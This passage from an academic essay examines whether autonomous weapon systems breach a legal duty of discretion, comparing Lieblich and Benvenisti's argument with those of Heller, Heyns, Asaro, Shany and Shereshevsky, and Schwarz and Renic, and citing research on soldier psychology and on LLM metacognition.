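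But the difference in risk in this example comes from how long each weapon takes to strike, not from who selects the target. If the loitering weapon searched for only 40 seconds, the risk of a family arriving would fall to the same 2 per cent, even though the weapon would still choose its own truck. A cruise missile, meanwhile, may spend hours flying to a building that a human chose. Schmitt and Thurnher mention an American one with a range of up to 2,000 miles. If nobody can redirect such a missile, the commander has bound his discretion for the whole flight, and Lieblich and Benvenisti should object to it as well. Yet they criticise the claim that killing is ethical only if the killer risks his own life on the ground that it could apply equally to drones, cruise missiles and high-altitude bombing, and so misses what is special about AWS. Their own argument is open to the same criticism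 if it also applies to cruise missiles that nobody can redirect.

The loitering weapon may also have an advantage over the shell, which will land on a family if one is there. The weapon might detect people beside the truck and hold its fire, in which case the 98 per cent is only the chance that a family turns up. Cases that the programmer did not think of are harder. Suppose that the mortar crew runs away and a family climbs onto the truck to escape. The camera shows a mortar truck with people aboard, which is what the weapon is programmed to attack, whereas a commander watching the farm would have seen the crew leave. Ford would let the commander rely on the machine's own precautions if reasonably certain that they would satisfy the law, but Lieblich and Benvenisti would not, however good the machine's record.

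The ICRC argued that the user of an AWS does not apply his intent to each attack, because he does not know exactly what it will strike, where or when. Heller replies that this is equally true of weapons that armed forces have used for decades without ethical objection. He cites the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, which a helicopter crew can drop after detecting a submarine and which goes after any submarine within its range. He also cites the CAPTOR, a Cold War deep-water mine that detected the sound of Soviet submarines and automatically released a torpedo at any that came close enough.

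The Mark 46 poses little difficulty for Lieblich and Benvenisti. It chooses its target, but soon after a human has judged that an enemy submarine is there, so they can treat it like the shell. The CAPTOR is harder for them because it waited a long time and then chose a target, with no human taking part at that stage. They could say that there are no civilians in a Soviet submarine, so nothing that matters is likely to change while the mine waits. That is plausible until the war ends, when an armistice would make the submarine an unlawful target but a mine that nobody had switched off would still sink it.

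This answer also works only if the duty of discretion excludes enemy sailors, but Lieblich has suggested that it might cover enemy troops. If it does, using a CAPTOR in war would have been unlawful. If it protects only civilians, an AWS could lawfully do the same job today.

Schwarz and Renic reject the comparison because the weapons that worry critics will use AI to identify targets by a much broader set of parameters and with far more autonomy. That fairly describes a weapon that searches for fighters in a town, but the difference is one of degree, as is the difference between 40 seconds and two hours. The comparisons support a duty to keep reconsidering an attack for as long as the facts could change. This duty would rule out many uses of AWS and some uses of older weapons, but it would not make AWS unlawful as a class.

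### Machines that learn

Premise 4 depends on the outdated view that a machine only runs rules its programmers wrote. Modern image-recognition software learns from large numbers of labelled pictures. Training adjusts the software's internal settings until it sorts the pictures correctly. Nobody writes the resulting rule or, in many cases, can even state it.

This is a problem for both sides. An army could freeze the settings before launch so that the weapon learned nothing while it circled the farm. Its discretion would still be bound in that sense, as Lieblich and Benvenisti argue. But neither they nor Heller can say as confidently that humans made the determinations. Humans chose the category "mortar truck", the pictures and the 95 per cent threshold, but the software learned from the pictures what a mortar truck looks like. Bo warns that an accuracy rate measured on one sample of data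 may not hold in new circumstances. Heller replies that no training prepares soldiers for every situation either, which is true, but a soldier may notice that a situation is new.

Researchers are now studying whether a machine can notice this, mostly in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a gap between what these models internally track about their own reliability and the confidence they express when asked. For *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), researchers trained ten models to predict their own accuracy on questions from science, medicine and arithmetic, then tested them on different topics to see whether the skill carried over. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, finds that models have some working metacognition, with substantial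 gaps. For instance, long chains of reasoning can improve a model's answers while making it worse at judging them.

This research concerns models answering questions, and targeting software may behave differently. Still, it weakens Lieblich's claim that programmers could not simply tell an AWS to freeze in complex situations. Software can compute an estimate of uncertainty, and a weapon could hold its fire and call a human whenever the estimate was too high. That would be useful if the estimate were good. But *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* points out that a model can reliably select a wrong answer, so the estimate might be near zero even when the software is wrong about the family on the mortar truck.

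Confidence is also not quite what Lieblich and Benvenisti meant by metacognition. The guard at the gate was sure that the boy was running, but doubted whether the order was meant for a boy with a ball. Yet if someone describes the gate, the order and the boy to a current language model, it will very likely answer that the order was not meant for this case. Lieblich and Benvenisti could say that the model only imitates such reasoning. But if no performance would ever persuade them, premise 4 is no longer a forecast about technology, and their proviso about the foreseeable future serves no purpose. Lieblich's paper is unclear on this point. He objects to AWS "as long as" they lack human-like metacognition, but ends by calling humans the only agents of "true" discretion.

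No critic seems to have argued against Lieblich and Benvenisti that an AWS could question its own rules. Such an argument, if successful, would refute premise 4, but it would also make it much harder to call the weapon a mere instrument. Heller, who disagrees with them about much else, has a reason not to make this argument, because his own claim that the machine decides nothing also assumes that the machine cannot question its rules.

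## Why discretion matters, compared with Heyns and Asaro on dignity

Even if no machine can question its own rules, a defender of autonomous weapons can ask why that matters if the machine kills fewer civilians than soldiers would. Lieblich and Benvenisti answer that discretion respects the individual and leads to better decisions over time. The first answer is close to the dignity argument, which holds that a machine's decision to kill someone wrongs that person, however accurate the machine is. The second depends on how well soldiers use their discretion, which psychologists have studied.

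### Heyns and Asaro

Christof Heyns made the dignity argument in a chapter of the same 2016 volume as Lieblich and Benvenisti's. In a passage that Heller quotes, Heyns writes that a machine "without morality or mortality" cannot do justice to the gravity of a decision to use force, even if it is more accurate than a human. He argues that "a human being should decide afresh" each time whether to use force, because otherwise killing becomes a mechanical process, which may amount to treating the victim as an object.

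Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in the *International Review of the Red Cross* in 2012 that human judgement is part of what justice is. In a passage that Shany and Shereshevsky quote, he wrote that "justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes" because any system of justice that applies to humans must rely on human reason. He thinks this is especially clear when an attacker weighs civilian deaths against a military objective. Neither has a fixed value that a machine could look up, and people partly settle the values as they judge. It seems to follow that software that reliably reproduced past judgements would still not be making a judgement.

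Heyns's demand for a fresh decision closely resembles the rule against fettering discretion. Heyns, Lieblich and Benvenisti would all object to a commander who decides on Monday whom a weapon may kill on Thursday, but for different reasons.

| | Heyns | Asaro | Lieblich and Benvenisti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does the killing wrong? | The victim, whom it reduces to an object | Anyone whose fate an automated process settles | The individual whose case the state did not consider |
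| Where does the duty come from? | Human dignity and the gravity of killing | The nature of justice | The state's executive power over individuals |
| Would better machines cure the wrong? | Better accuracy would not | No, because the process would still be automated | Better accuracy would not, but metacognition might |
| Does the duty protect enemy soldiers? | Yes | Apparently, since he includes their lives in the weighing | It "might" |

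Heyns was less absolute in his 2013 report to the UN. Heller points out that Heyns wrote there that if programmers could make AWS comply with IHL better than the human alternatives, there might even be an obligation to use them. Heyns offered this as one consideration among several, so it may not mark a change of mind. His concern for enemy soldiers is clearest in a 2017 article, quoted by Shany and Shereshevsky, where he observes that a human may hold back from killing even when the law allows it.

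### Due process on the battlefield

Lieblich objected in Geneva that dignity arguments apply peacetime standards of due process to war, and this objection is most damaging to Asaro. A gunner who shells an enemy battery does not decide what its crew deserve, as a judge does when sentencing a burglar. The law lets him kill them even if they are blameless conscripts. Asaro therefore has to show that choosing a target is a matter of justice before he can object that a machine is dispensing justice.

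Heyns's position is easier to defend, because killing is grave whether or not it resembles a court's sentence. But he still has to explain why that gravity calls for a fresh decision about each person, when soldiers have always killed groups of people at once.

Lieblich and Benvenisti justify applying peacetime rules to war by premise 1, that war is executive action against individuals. But the European Court of Human Rights has accepted that premise only in part, and a lawyer who rejects it will think that they, too, apply those rules without justification.

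### Heller's objections to dignity

Lieblich and Benvenisti's first justification appeals to dignity, so objections to the dignity argument may apply to it. Heller makes several such objections in his 2023 article, but he does not direct them at Lieblich and Benvenisti. He cites them in footnotes for points on which he agrees with them.

Heller's main objection is that armies already kill people whom they treat as faceless. His examples include a B-52 crew bombing from 25,000 feet, artillery firing back at guns that radar has located, and "signature strikes", in which drones attack groups of unidentified men who fit a pattern associated with terrorism. None of these attacks is respectful if respect means considering each person's own case.

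Lieblich and Benvenisti could answer by weakening the duty. *British Oxygen* required the ministry only to stay willing to listen, not to know every applicant. Similarly, a drone crew would not need to know who the men below are, as long as it would call off the strike if it saw that they were carrying a coffin to a burial. An artillery crew could also meet this duty by staying open to such facts until it fires. This makes the duty workable, but it requires only minimal respect, and few people would say that a barrage treats the men under it with dignity.

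Heller also doubts that victims care what kills them. Someone under a falling bomb cannot tell whether a person or a program released it, and a victim might prefer a machine that does not act from racial hatred to a soldier with a flamethrower. That is a fair answer to writers who appeal to the victim's feelings. It does not affect Lieblich and Benvenisti's argument, because an official who fetters his discretion wrongs the applicant even if the applicant never learns how the official decided.

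The objection about lives lost is more serious for them. Heller complains that deontologists would ban AWS even if the weapons killed fewer civilians, and Lieblich makes the same point with his own example of ten deaths against twenty. But if bound discretion is arbitrary whatever the outcome, the duty of discretion also requires the state to send the troops.

Heller argues that the duty of constant care in Article 57(1) would oblige a state to use an AWS instead of soldiers if it could reduce civilian casualties by doing so. Lieblich and Benvenisti use the same provision to support the duty of discretion. A state cannot follow both readings where the machine would spare more civilians. Heller's reading is closer to the text, which is about sparing civilians.

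### The freedom not to shoot

Shany and Shereshevsky try to explain what would be wrong with an autonomous weapon that obeyed international humanitarian law better than soldiers do. They are among the few who discuss Lieblich and Benvenisti's argument, though only briefly. They note that the argument comes from administrative law, and group it with Asaro's as a dignity-based claim that killing needs human reflection and discretion to be justified.

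They then raise a problem for everyone in the group. If programmers have enabled a weapon to carry out an attack that IHL permits, it is unclear how their decision differs morally from that of a soldier on the battlefield, who may himself be relying on coordinates from a distant command centre that uses AI. In a footnote to this objection they cite Lieblich and Benvenisti again, this time apparently as fellow critics of the dignity argument. Lieblich and Benvenisti would again answer with a point about timing.

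Shany and Shereshevsky instead locate the difference between human soldiers and autonomous weapons in the soldier's freedom not to shoot. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but did not feel like it. The law of war permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never obliges them to, so a human can always decline, out of pity or on a whim. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that this freedom preserves the soldier's humanity and lets the person being targeted hope to be spared. They also fear that autonomous weapons would always use all the force the law permits, whereas human armies use it selectively.

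This freedom differs from administrative discretion. An official must decide on relevant grounds, and a man's trousers have no bearing on whether he is a threat. If a ministry awarded a grant because of the applicant's appearance, a rival could challenge the award. Lieblich and Benvenisti want soldiers to think about the case, whereas Shany and Shereshevsky defend a freedom that includes acting without a reason. A machine with metacognition that considered every case carefully, and then always fired when the law allowed, might satisfy the duty of discretion, but it would not satisfy Shany and Shereshevsky.

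Their inclusion of whims creates a difficulty. A programmer could make a weapon spare one lawful target in ten at random, which would leave the outcome open and give the target grounds for hope. Presumably they would not accept this as a substitute for Orwell's decision not to shoot, so they must value a person's choice rather than uncertainty. But whether to launch an AWS and what to leave off its target list are also human choices, which brings back their own question about the programmer.

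One of Shany and Shereshevsky's two caveats is that other considerations could outweigh their argument, particularly if AWS dramatically outperformed humans and considerably reduced suffering. They claim only to have made AWS harder to defend on such grounds, and do not say how much harder. This still gives them a better answer than Lieblich and Benvenisti have to the case of ten deaths against twenty, because they can say that saving enough lives would outweigh their objection.

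They also acknowledge that engineers might build an AWS that imitated human restraint by sometimes holding its fire when the law allowed it to shoot. That would weaken their argument from the permissive structure of the law. They are less sure how it would affect their argument about choice, since a programmer would have scripted the restraint too. They see few signs that states plan to build such a weapon.

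In a 2025 reply to other critics, Heller rejects the idea that mercy towards lawful targets makes war more humane. He thinks its unintended consequences are more likely to make war less humane. For example, the man Orwell spared could have shot one of Orwell's comrades the next morning.

### Tired and frightened soldiers

The second justification, better decisions over time, looks strong when the official is calm, like the guard at the gate who spares the boy with the ball. Heller discusses a similar example from Human Rights Watch, in which a frightened mother runs after her sons as they play with toy guns near a soldier. Heller accepts that a human would recognise the game better than a machine if the guns look real and the mother shouts nothing informative.

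Heller then makes the soldier a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and recently saw a close friend die, and the boys are fifteen. He thinks this soldier is very likely to make a mistake, and that critics of autonomous weapons have been comparing machines with an ideal soldier who does not exist.

In one of the experiments he cites, Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues (2012) asked police officers to decide whether to shoot a series of suspects. Some suspects had a gun and others were trying to surrender. When the researchers made the officers anxious, the proportion of wrong decisions almost doubled, to nearly 20 per cent. The researchers took this to mean that the officers shot about one surrendering suspect in five. This result bears directly on the duty of discretion because Lieblich relies on surrender to extend the duty to enemy troops.

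Heller also cites Rolf Larsen's 2001 study of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian military cadets, which found that 59 per cent were willing to follow an order to shoot at people whom nobody could positively identify as combatants. Heller gives no figure for rested cadets, so the result does not show how much of this was due to exhaustion. It also implies that about 41 per cent were unwilling, whereas a weapon programmed with the same order would have fired every time. A programmer could instead instruct the weapon never to fire without positive identification, and it would follow that rule without being affected by fatigue. Whether a soldier or a weapon does better depends on whether the order is a good one, and an army needs people who can refuse bad orders.

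Evidence about how people revise their judgements is more damaging to Lieblich and Benvenisti's argument. Heller describes experiments in which operators of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system watched aircraft that gave mixed signs of being friend or foe. A misleading sign caused more errors if it came early, because the operators stuck to their first impression. In 2021 an American drone strike on a car in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military had expected a suicide attack from a car of that model, and the operators did not reconsider when they saw people moving around unexpectedly. The general who investigated blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

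Lieblich had already acknowledged that people cite human failings as a reason to favour AWS. But the evidence weakens his second justification, which is about results. An army can also improve its decisions over time without leaving discretion to the last moment. After a mistaken attack, engineers could correct the software in every weapon before the next mission, whereas Heller argues that training does little to rid soldiers of their biases. Last-moment discretion would then matter mainly for surprises during a mission, such as the family who climb onto the mortar truck.

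### The 2025 symposium

In May 2025 the *Harvard National Security Journal* published replies to Heller's article and his answer to them. The strongest reply came from Schwarz and Renic, who do not cite Lieblich and Benvenisti but whose argument is relevant to both justifications. In response to Heller's complaint about ideal soldiers, they say that he makes a similar mistake by comparing real soldiers with ideal machines.

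Heller cites a system that sorted photographs of consumer goods with 94.78 per cent accuracy, and another that recognised some types of weapon with nearly 95 per cent certainty. Schwarz and Renic trace the first figure to company material and the second to a promotional video for a product that looks for hidden weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels. Neither figure measures how reliably a weapon would recognise a camouflaged fighter through smoke. Schwarz and Renic also say that small differences between the training data and what the sensors pick up can substantially change what a weapon does.

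They also doubt that removing emotion makes war less violent. In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Renic and Schwarz revived a warning that systematic and dispassionate killing leads to more violence, because a system that never tires can kill on a larger scale than an angry soldier committing an atrocity. They trace the warning to the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the philosopher Günther Anders.

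Heller concedes that companies exaggerate and that states must not rely on their claims. He replies that a state may use an AWS in a particular kind of combat only if it can show that the weapon would comply with IHL there at least as well as soldiers would. He thinks that AWS may pass this test soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps only after decades, or never, in dense cities. He also points out that his critics have not challenged the psychological research, and adds that no exercise can expose a recruit to a realistic fear of death.

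Heller makes the right comparison, and he concedes a lot to his critics by putting the burden on the state. But his evidence is strong only on humans. To use the 20 per cent error rate of anxious police officers in favour of AWS, he would need the error rate of a machine facing the same suspects, and a promotional video does not provide that.

Bo argues in her reply that asking whether machines are better than humans is the wrong question, because many states intend the two to work together. Heller answers that armies should keep humans in the loop only if they cannot trust the machine, because a human who distrusts accurate recommendations will make the results worse. This argument directly challenges Lieblich and Benvenisti's demand that humans make the final decision, although Heller does not mention them here.

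He overlooks the difference between deciding to attack and being able to stop an attack. Suppose a machine proposes 100 attacks, of which five would wrongly hit civilians. A tired officer who can only veto attacks stops one of the five, and also stops ten of the 95 lawful attacks. The army then makes four wrongful attacks instead of five, and ten enemy targets escape. The officer has performed badly, but he has not added a wrongful attack. Much of Heller's evidence concerns people who shoot when they should not, an error that an officer with only a veto cannot make.

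Lieblich and Benvenisti could therefore defend a final human decision without claiming that soldiers judge better than machines. The veto would have drawbacks, since a mortar crew that escapes may go on to kill civilians, and waiting for an officer may mean missing the one minute when the road is empty. An army that wanted AWS for their speed would consider these drawbacks serious.
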